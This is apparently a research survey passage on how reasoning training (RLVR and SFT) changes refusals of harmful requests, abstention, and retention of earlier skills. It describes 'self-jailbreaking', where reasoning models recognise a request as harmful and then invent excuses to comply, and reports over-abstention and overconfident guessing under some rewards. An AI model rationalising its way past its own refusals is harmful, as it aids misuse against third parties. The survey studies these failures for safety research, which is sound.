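Cho and colleagues gave five sets of harmful prompts to six models before and after RLVR, and to two before and after SFT on reasoning traces. The largest set, BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The other four have between 40 and 178 prompts each, on hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful questions. One classifier scored each response from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful), and another judged whether it was harmful.

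Across all prompts, the mean harmfulness score changed by −0.019 after RLVR (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006), compared with +0.828 after SFT. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT.

The RLVR averages hide large differences between models. The last column of the table below is the average of the published rates for the five prompt sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

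| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses on BeaverTails | Change over all five sets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | RL on mathematics | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
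| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average decline in harmful responses after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This mathematics model had no instruction tuning, so it had no trained refusals to lose. Before RL, it gave harmful responses to most of the BeaverTails prompts. A lower rate afterwards does not mean that it learned to refuse, because useless or irrelevant answers also count as harmless.

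The share of harmful responses rose in all three runs that started from instruct models. The increases for the two 7-billion-parameter models are small enough to be noise, and the code-trained model's harmfulness score fell. But the 32-billion-parameter model's score on BeaverTails rose from 1.091 to 1.348, nearly five standard errors, while its results on the other four sets hardly changed. Cho and colleagues tested only for a rise in the pooled average, where falls in models without safety training can cancel out a rise like this one.

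SFT raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses roughly four to nine times as much as RLVR did. But RLVR also improved the model's math much less. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH-500, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of one problem out of 30. The two SFT models reached 92–93% on MATH-500 and 53–60% on AIME. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether RL itself weakens refusals less than SFT or only did so here because it changed the model less. A longer RL run that improved reasoning as much as SFT did might weaken refusals further.

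Cho and colleagues gave every model a bare request followed by "Let's think step by step", without the chat format normally used with instruct models. They found that the wording of this template changed the scores, so both the starting rates and the changes could differ in ordinary use.

A small decline would be consistent with the Enron test, in which refusals of requests for email addresses fell by about five points in two models and stayed the same in the third.

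### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach found much larger effects. They gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test, and let each model reason for 500 tokens. Another language model scored the final answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help), and any score above 1 counted as harmful. By this measure, the reasoning models complied with 60–95% of the requests.

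The models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked whether the same requests were safe or unsafe, they correctly classified 95–99% as unsafe. Their reasoning often described a request as illegal or unethical, then gave a justification for complying anyway. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then described how to steal the details. Other models treated the question as hypothetical or looked for legal exceptions.

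Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of excuse users normally invent to get around its refusals. It occurred in 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, and in more than 85% of these cases the model had first recognised the harm. The training data for s1.1, a reasoning model made by SFT on only 1,000 examples, contained no such excuses.

To see what had changed inside the model, they compared the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 with its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the starting model about 100 questions on safety-related topics, sometimes instructing it to comply and sometimes to refuse. The difference between its average activations in the two cases gives a "compliance direction". They built a second direction for the model's internal estimate of how harmful a request is. Projecting a model's activations onto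 either direction measures how strongly they express that property.

At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the starting model scored strongly negative for compliance and s1.1 strongly positive. Training had therefore made s1.1 more inclined to comply before it produced any excuse. The excuses then added to this effect. In 102 cases checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When Yong and Bach had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, it barely changed either score. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

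These experiments support the explanation for s1.1. Because s1.1 learned to reason through SFT, the experiments don't show that RLVR moves a model along the same compliance direction.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect of reasoning on responses to harmful requests while keeping the model's weights the same. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using requests from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, and had another language model judge the responses.

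| Qwen3 model | Unsafe final answers, thinking off | Unsafe final answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made all four models somewhat less safe, although the difference for the largest model could be chance. If unsafe reasoning counts even when the final answer is a refusal, the unsafe rate rises by 5 to 13 points. These increases are consistent with self-jailbreaking but far smaller than the change Yong and Bach found between starting models and reasoning models. Most of that change must therefore come from the training or from differences between the tests.

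Models that reason at length do not always comply this often. Chen and colleagues, who also used StrongREJECT, found that the released Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers in only 8.3% and 4.5% of cases. Two models trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces did so in 63.6% and 54.0%. But the larger Qwen3 model gave harmful responses to 35% of the requests in HarmBench, another test, so a low rate on one set of requests is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

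### How far the two papers conflict

Comparing Yong and Bach's results with those of Cho and colleagues requires knowing how each model was trained to reason. Of Yong and Bach's nine models, five had SFT only and one had SFT followed by RL. They list two others as trained with RL only, and the training of the last is unknown.

One of these is Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. Yong and Bach compare it with Qwen2.5-Instruct, but they note in a footnote that Nvidia started from a model already trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Similar models complied with more than half of the StrongREJECT requests without further RL, so Nemotron may have stopped refusing harmful requests before its RL began.

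The other model, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, did learn to reason through RL alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. But they started from the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base rather than the instruct model. If UniReason complies with harmful requests, it may be because no one trained it to refuse them, as with the pretrained models Cho and colleagues tested.

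Neither paper shows RLVR removing refusals from an instruct model. Cho and colleagues report three RLVR runs on instruct models, which showed small increases in harmful responses. Both papers found that the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which was trained with SFT, complied with harmful requests far more often than its starting model.

Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking as occurring across training methods, including RL alone. Their models are evidence that reasoning models behave this way, but not that RL caused the behaviour. Cho and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR maintains or improves safety is also too strong for instruct models, because their largest one became less safe.

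The percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable because they depend heavily on the prompts and the judge. When Latif and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench, one judge rated 12.3% of its answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge rated 28.2% as fulfilling the harmful request. Only a change in a model's rate on the same prompts, scored by the same judge, can show what training did.

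### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so Latif and colleagues could track the model's refusals from pretraining to RL. They tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its training splits into two branches, one producing an ordinary instruct model and the other a reasoning model called Think.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
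|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The figures are the shares of final answers that were unsafe. SFT, which included safety examples, accounts for most of the improvement in both branches. Preference tuning then raised the unsafe rates again, and RL lowered them on SORRY-Bench. At least on that test, the final instruct model's rate is higher than its SFT version's because of preference tuning, not RL. This agrees with the Olmo team's own safety score for the smaller reasoning model, which rose during RL.

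Think was already less safe than Instruct after SFT, before any RL. The branches used different data, so learning to reason may not have caused the gap. The comparison does show that a reasoning model can still refuse most harmful requests after RLVR, provided it learned to refuse them beforehand.

Olmo 3 also allows a comparison of RL subjects. Ettinger and colleagues ran RLVR directly on the pretrained model in five versions: mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat and a mixture. They removed any overlap between the RL questions and the pretraining data, so memorised answers should not affect the comparison. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found these unsafe rates:

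- general chat, 55.7%
- mathematics, 35.1%
- code, 25.7%
- the mixture, 20.2%
- instruction following, 10.3%

The pretrained model's rate was 39.0%, so RL on general chat made the model clearly less safe. RL on mathematics had little effect. The rate fell by 3.9 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 3.8 on AILuminate. With roughly 440 and 1,200 prompts respectively, neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

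The low rate for instruction following is surprising, since these models had no separate safety training stage. The rate may not reflect refusals, because an answer too poor to help with the harmful request also counts as safe. Latif and colleagues gave the pretrained model a plain text prompt and the RL models a chat format, which could explain part of any difference between them.

These results suggest that RL on mathematics neither teaches a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests nor makes it much more dangerous. They do not show what the same training would do to an instruct model, for which the two mathematics runs by Cho and colleagues remain the most direct evidence.

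### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Several 2026 studies of fine-tuning on harmless data help explain why SFT and RL might have different effects, though they disagree about how much ordinary data weakens refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models complied with more than half of the harmful requests in one test, even when trained on the least damaging examples. The paper attributes this to general drift in the weights, which the choice of examples can make better or worse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage, and that refusals weakened most when training replaced the model's own refusals with answers.

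That finding suggests a reason why RL on mathematics might do little harm. An instruct model hardly ever refuses a mathematics problem, so there are few refusals for the training to replace. Training sets with questions that the model sometimes declines could have a larger effect. (They could also reduce abstention.)

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained several models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether all the weights could change. The further a model moved from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, the lower its safety score. Larger models lost less safety than smaller ones at the same divergence. Helpfulness also fell, and it nearly collapsed in every model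 at a KL divergence of around 0.3 per token.

Huan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with RL and others with SFT on reasoning traces from a larger model, using the same questions for both methods. Measured by KL divergence, the RL model's outputs stayed much closer to the original model's, on both reasoning and other tasks. If refusals weaken because training moves a model away from the original, this could explain why RLVR has weakened them less than SFT, although Huan and colleagues did not test refusals.

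RL does not always protect refusals, however. Sabbaghi and colleagues also used GRPO to make their models more helpful, training on general instructions instead of problems with checkable answers, and this too reduced safety. This fits the Olmo 3 result, where RL on general chat did the most harm. Unlike a check on an arithmetic result, a reward for helpful answers can directly favour compliance.

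In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) looked for the cause of weakened refusals in the model's internal activations. Earlier work had found that a small set of directions in these activations controls refusal. As fine-tuning progressed, harmful requests activated these directions less, the directions themselves shifted, and the model complied more often. But the main demonstration of this breakdown used ten harmful training examples, so it does not show that training on mathematics weakens refusals in the same way.

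### Protecting and restoring refusals

Developers can often restore refusals with little data. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 from its original instruct model, adding examples in which a model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Fifty of these, alongside the 1,000 reasoning examples, were enough for it to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in mathematics or science. About 37% of the reasoning traces that led to safe answers still contained excuses for complying, but the model's compliance score had fallen, which suggests that the general inclination to comply matters more than the excuses.

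Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to make refusals sturdier before any further training. Standard GRPO maximises the average reward, so it can accept a model that usually refuses but sometimes fails badly. They instead maximise the lowest average reward that a model within a certain KL distance could have. For a given prompt, this amounts to maximising

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

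where $r$ is the safety reward and a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose that one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.8, so standard GRPO rates them equally. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the new objective gives the first model 0.8 and the second only about 0.32. In their experiments, models trained this way kept more of their refusals after later SFT on mathematics than models trained with standard GRPO, and learned the mathematics about equally well.

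RL can also strengthen refusals if the reward covers them. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL with a safety reward increased refusals by Qwen3-8B in high-risk categories, while SFT produced smaller or inconsistent gains.

A safety reward does not guarantee safer behaviour. Latif and colleagues used GRPO with a safety reward to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and added a safety instruction to every training prompt. The model earned high rewards during training, but without the instruction, 15.2% of its responses were unsafe, almost the same as the 15.4% before training. Another method reduced the share to 9.9%. It tries random changes to the weights, favours those that score well and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. That run used different training data and a different number of samples, so the result does not show that the method is better than GRPO in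 general.

Chen and colleagues also had mixed results with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward. On StrongREJECT, GRPO cut harmful answers from 63.6% to 24.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, but raised them from 8.3% to 32.0% in Qwen3-4B. They attribute such failures partly to prompts on which all the sampled answers are unsafe, a limitation that RL for unlearning shares. After they added safe example answers for the model to imitate and made other changes to the training, Qwen3-4B gave no harmful answers on that test.

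## Saying "I don't know" after reasoning training

RL on mathematics rarely involves harmful requests, so it puts little direct pressure on safety refusals. It is more likely to affect abstention, because on every problem the model can either attempt an answer or admit that it doesn't know, and the usual reward favours the attempt.

Models trained to reason abstain far less than ordinary instruct models. SFT on reasoning traces is enough to cause this, and there is direct evidence that RL on mathematics does too. A model that attempts more answers can also disclose more stored facts without recalling them any better.

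### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. An answer with probability $q$ of being correct then gets $q$ on average, so guessing is better than abstaining even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes much of the confident guessing in language models to this kind of scoring, which most benchmarks also use.

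A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, an attempt earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda,$$

which is positive only if $q>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 therefore sets a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under the first penalty, so the model should give it. Under the second it earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

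When wrong answers carry no penalty, GRPO directly discourages abstaining. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, three are wrong and four are "I don't know", training discourages each abstention exactly as much as each mistake. A group without a correct answer has no effect, so the pressure comes only from problems that the model sometimes solves, where abstaining misses a chance to answer correctly. This becomes harmful if the model also abstains less on questions that it cannot answer.

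### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reasoning training changes how often models say "I don't know". They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on a solvable problem that reply earned a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

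To make unanswerable problems, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable ones in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question itself. One altered problem says that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, then asks for "the previous angle". Two of the researchers checked 300 altered problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable. The test set contains 246 human-verified problems. The researchers also used 600 unanswerable word problems and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the existing datasets UMWP and SelfAware, respectively.

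Abstention fell in all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before RL and 8% afterwards. Abstention rates were already low before RL, averaging between 0 and 20% across the tests, and most were close to zero afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only "I don't know". The table compares the models after ordinary RL with those after the mixed training.

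| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, altered problems | Abstention, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

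The three larger models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems, but their scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) fell by a few points. The losses on AMC 2023 were larger but are less certain, because that test has only 40 problems. Excess caution cannot easily explain the largest loss, ten points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because that model hardly ever abstained on mathematics. It learned to abstain only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set, and it then abstained on an average of about 90% of problems across the unanswerable tests.

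Adding many more unanswerable problems can hurt because it can reward a model for abstaining on problems it could have solved. Suppose a model cannot tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, and let $q$ be its chance of solving a given problem if that problem is solvable. If a share $u$ of the problems is unanswerable, "I don't know" earns an average reward of $u$ and an attempt earns $(1-u)q$. With $u$ at 10%, abstaining earns more reward when $q$ is below about 11%. With $u$ at 50%, an attempt never earns more than abstaining, however good the model is. Real models can partly tell the difference, but adding unanswerable problems still makes abstaining more rewarding. With half the training set unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct held steady.

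### Transfer to factual questions

SelfAware contains factual questions unrelated to the training problems, such as where all aliens are located. RL on solvable mathematics still made the models abstain less on these questions, and adding unanswerable mathematics made them abstain much more.

Shi and colleagues take the second change as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The test can't show this, because it includes only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The mathematics tests rule out such blanket caution in mathematics, but there was no matching test with answerable factual questions. Questions that nobody can answer also differ from questions that have an answer the model hasn't memorized, such as a stranger's email address.

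Training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. *DeclineCraft* (2026) evaluated models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain when answering from retrieved documents. One 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned version declined.

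### Attempt inflation

A model that abstains less often can look more knowledgeable. Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation and illustrate it with results from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Zeng and colleagues gave instruct and reasoning models factual questions from SimpleQA and FreshQA and asked them to state their confidence in each answer.

They measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of 0.6.

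In the table, "shared" questions are those that both the instruct and reasoning models attempted. The last column covers questions that only the reasoning model attempted.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy, shared | ECE, shared | Accuracy, newly attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% |
| DeepCoder-14B (SFT, then RL) | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% |
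| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B (SFT, then RL) | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% |

The Qwen-based reasoning models attempted nearly every question but showed no gain in knowledge. Skywork-OR1-32B attempted about 2,400 more questions than the instruct model. At 3.2% accuracy, those extra attempts would produce about 80 correct answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones, so the instruct model had usually been right to abstain.

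DeepSeek-R1 also attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, and much better calibrated. Extra attempts cannot explain that gain in accuracy. R1 does seem to recall more, as one would expect if thinking helps models retrieve stored facts, but almost nine in ten of its answers to questions V3 had not attempted were wrong.

### How much of the change comes from RL

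In the Qwen rows, abstentions had almost vanished after SFT on reasoning traces, and the RL that followed changed the counts only from 102 to 103 and from 76 to 63. RL had few abstentions left to remove, so these rows don't show whether it is harmful.

The two SFT models started from pretrained models rather than from the instruct models in the table, so they may never have learned to abstain. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested two other SFT models that did start from instruct models. Unattempted questions fell from 2,492 to 43 in one and from 1,107 to 78 in the other, so SFT on reasoning traces can by itself remove most abstention. Comparing DeepSeek V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because R1 is not a direct RL continuation of V3.

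RL may have reversed some of the loss of calibration. Both RL models had slightly lower ECE on the shared questions than the SFT models they started from, and ECE fell more on AIME problems, from 0.342 to 0.222 for the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.183 for the larger. Learning to reason also does not always reduce abstention. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's o1 left more factual questions unattempted than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

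The clearest evidence of how each training stage affects abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack a crucial detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model whose training ended with RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions. In both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, SFT and preference tuning increased correct abstention in most categories, and RLVR then reduced it.

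*AbstentionBench* is better known for another result, that abstention dropped by an average of 24% in reasoning models. That figure comes from two models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which learned to reason through SFT. It is therefore weak evidence about RL, and two models are too few to represent reasoning models in general.

The case against RL on mathematics therefore depends mainly on the four models that Shi and colleagues trained and on Tülu 3. That is still more direct evidence than we have for safety refusals, where the few RL runs on instruct models produced only small changes.

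Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning improved calibration where accuracy also rose, but made models more overconfident on SimpleQA, where accuracy had levelled off.

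### Newer models

The gap persists in more recent open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared instruct and reasoning versions from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing. The instruct versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse at abstaining. The reasoning models typically noticed that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, though released pairs can differ in other ways.

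Abstention rates also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of four open models with a stated scoring rule that gave answering a higher expected score than abstaining only above 75% confidence. On average, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

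Frontier models respond to the stakes, but not enough. Moon describes an earlier test in which four of them abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains would have.

Moon's checkpoints also show that overconfidence can come from sources other than RL on checkable answers. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and accuracy grew by about nine points between SFT and preference tuning.

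### Rewards for abstaining

The obvious remedy is to reward "I don't know" more than a mistake. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a mistake. In its experiments, an ordinary right-or-wrong reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved a meaningful amount. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under these values, a model should answer any question it has more than a 50% chance of getting right, and that this threshold is the same for every question. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining, from 1 on questions the model never gets right in training to −1 on questions it always gets right.

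*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) adds a reward for explaining why a question can't be answered. On an unanswerable question, its 3-billion-parameter model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. To discourage overuse, "I don't know" receives a penalty of 1 on a solvable problem, while a wrong answer receives none. The model became much better at recognising unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO to penalise reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

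A larger penalty for wrong answers should make a model more cautious, but GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that two of eight answers are wrong and six are abstentions. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Without the division, the advantages would be −0.75 and −6.75. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most groups contain only one or two different rewards, so the penalty's size seldom affects training.

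He and colleagues removed the division, scaled the rewards to keep training stable, and stated a target accuracy in each prompt. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The method worked much less well for obscure facts, where the model could not reliably distinguish the questions it could answer correctly from those it could not. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary RLVR.

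*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties for wrong answers can also lead a model to refuse everything. If answering every question would lose points overall, early training favours abstaining, even on questions that the model can solve. Once the model almost never answers, nearly every group of eight sampled responses consists entirely of abstentions with equal rewards, and learning stops. The KL penalty should pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, but its effect on the decision to answer also fades. In one test, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with the rewards that *TruthRL* uses, so whether those rewards work may depend on the model and the mix of questions.

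Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and state its confidence, and that the developer hide answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. Training rewards the model for being correct and for judging its confidence accurately. This would suit ordinary questions better than private data, because the model would still produce private details, such as an address, before the developer hid them.

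### More attempts or better recall

A disclosure test can mistake willingness to answer for better recall. Suppose that a model attempts to give a person's email address in 10% of its responses, and 5% of the attempts are correct. It then gives the right address in 0.5% of responses, and the chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples is about 5%. Training could change this in two ways:

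- If the model attempts an answer in 50% of responses and is no more accurate, it gives the right address in 2.5% of them.
- If it still attempts 10% but is right in 25% of those attempts, it also gives the right address in 2.5%.

For both models, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples (recall@10) rises to about 22%, even though only the second has better access to what it stored.

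Counting attempts distinguishes the two cases in this example. With real models, researchers also need to compare accuracy on the same people, because a model that starts attempting harder questions will look less accurate overall even if its recall hasn't changed. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of unattempted questions, accuracy on the shared questions and a measure of calibration alongside any headline score.

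Another method is to forbid abstention and test the model before and after training. Moon instructed models never to abstain, and He and colleagues set the target accuracy to zero. In that condition, their 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.4% of all questions correctly, almost the same as the 58.2% for ordinary RLVR, even though the two models behaved very differently when they could abstain. If forced recall of addresses stays the same after training while ordinary recall rises, the model has become more likely to attempt an answer, not better at recalling addresses. The method is weaker for private data because an instruct model may refuse on safety grounds even when told not to abstain.

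Zhang and Mireshghallah did not report a forced-answer test for the Enron addresses. Their decoys and precision check concern invented addresses, and their count of refusal phrases only roughly measures attempts. Their reward for a wrong guess was also at least as high as for "I don't know", so some increase in attempts would be unsurprising.

Training on mathematics alone could have the same effect, since it made Shi and colleagues' models less likely to abstain on factual questions. None of these abstention studies included requests for private data, so whether such a model would also try to give more email addresses is untested. If it did, most of the extra addresses would probably be wrong, since only between 2% and 11% of the newly attempted answers in Zeng and colleagues' experiment were correct.

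## Whether earlier knowledge and skills survive

Training a neural network on a new task often makes it worse at things it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Several teams have found that RL causes far less forgetting than SFT, even when nothing in the training objective protects earlier abilities. Average scores on other subjects have hardly fallen in language models trained with RL on mathematics alone.

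Most of this evidence comes from training on a single task and testing on well-known benchmarks. RL has caused substantial forgetting in models trained on a series of unfamiliar tasks. Average scores can also stay steady despite many individual losses.

### RL and SFT at equal gains

A model may forget less because it has learned less, so a fair comparison has to account for how much each model learned. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of three tasks, which were mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The versions had different training settings, and some were trained with GRPO and others with SFT. The GRPO versions received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

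The researchers then tested the models on six older benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), IFEval (following precise instructions) and HumanEval (programming). For each method, they compared the versions that no other version beat on both new learning and retention. As the RL models got better at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly the same. The SFT models improved only with large losses on those benchmarks. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old scores.

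In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models.

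| Model | Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
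| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
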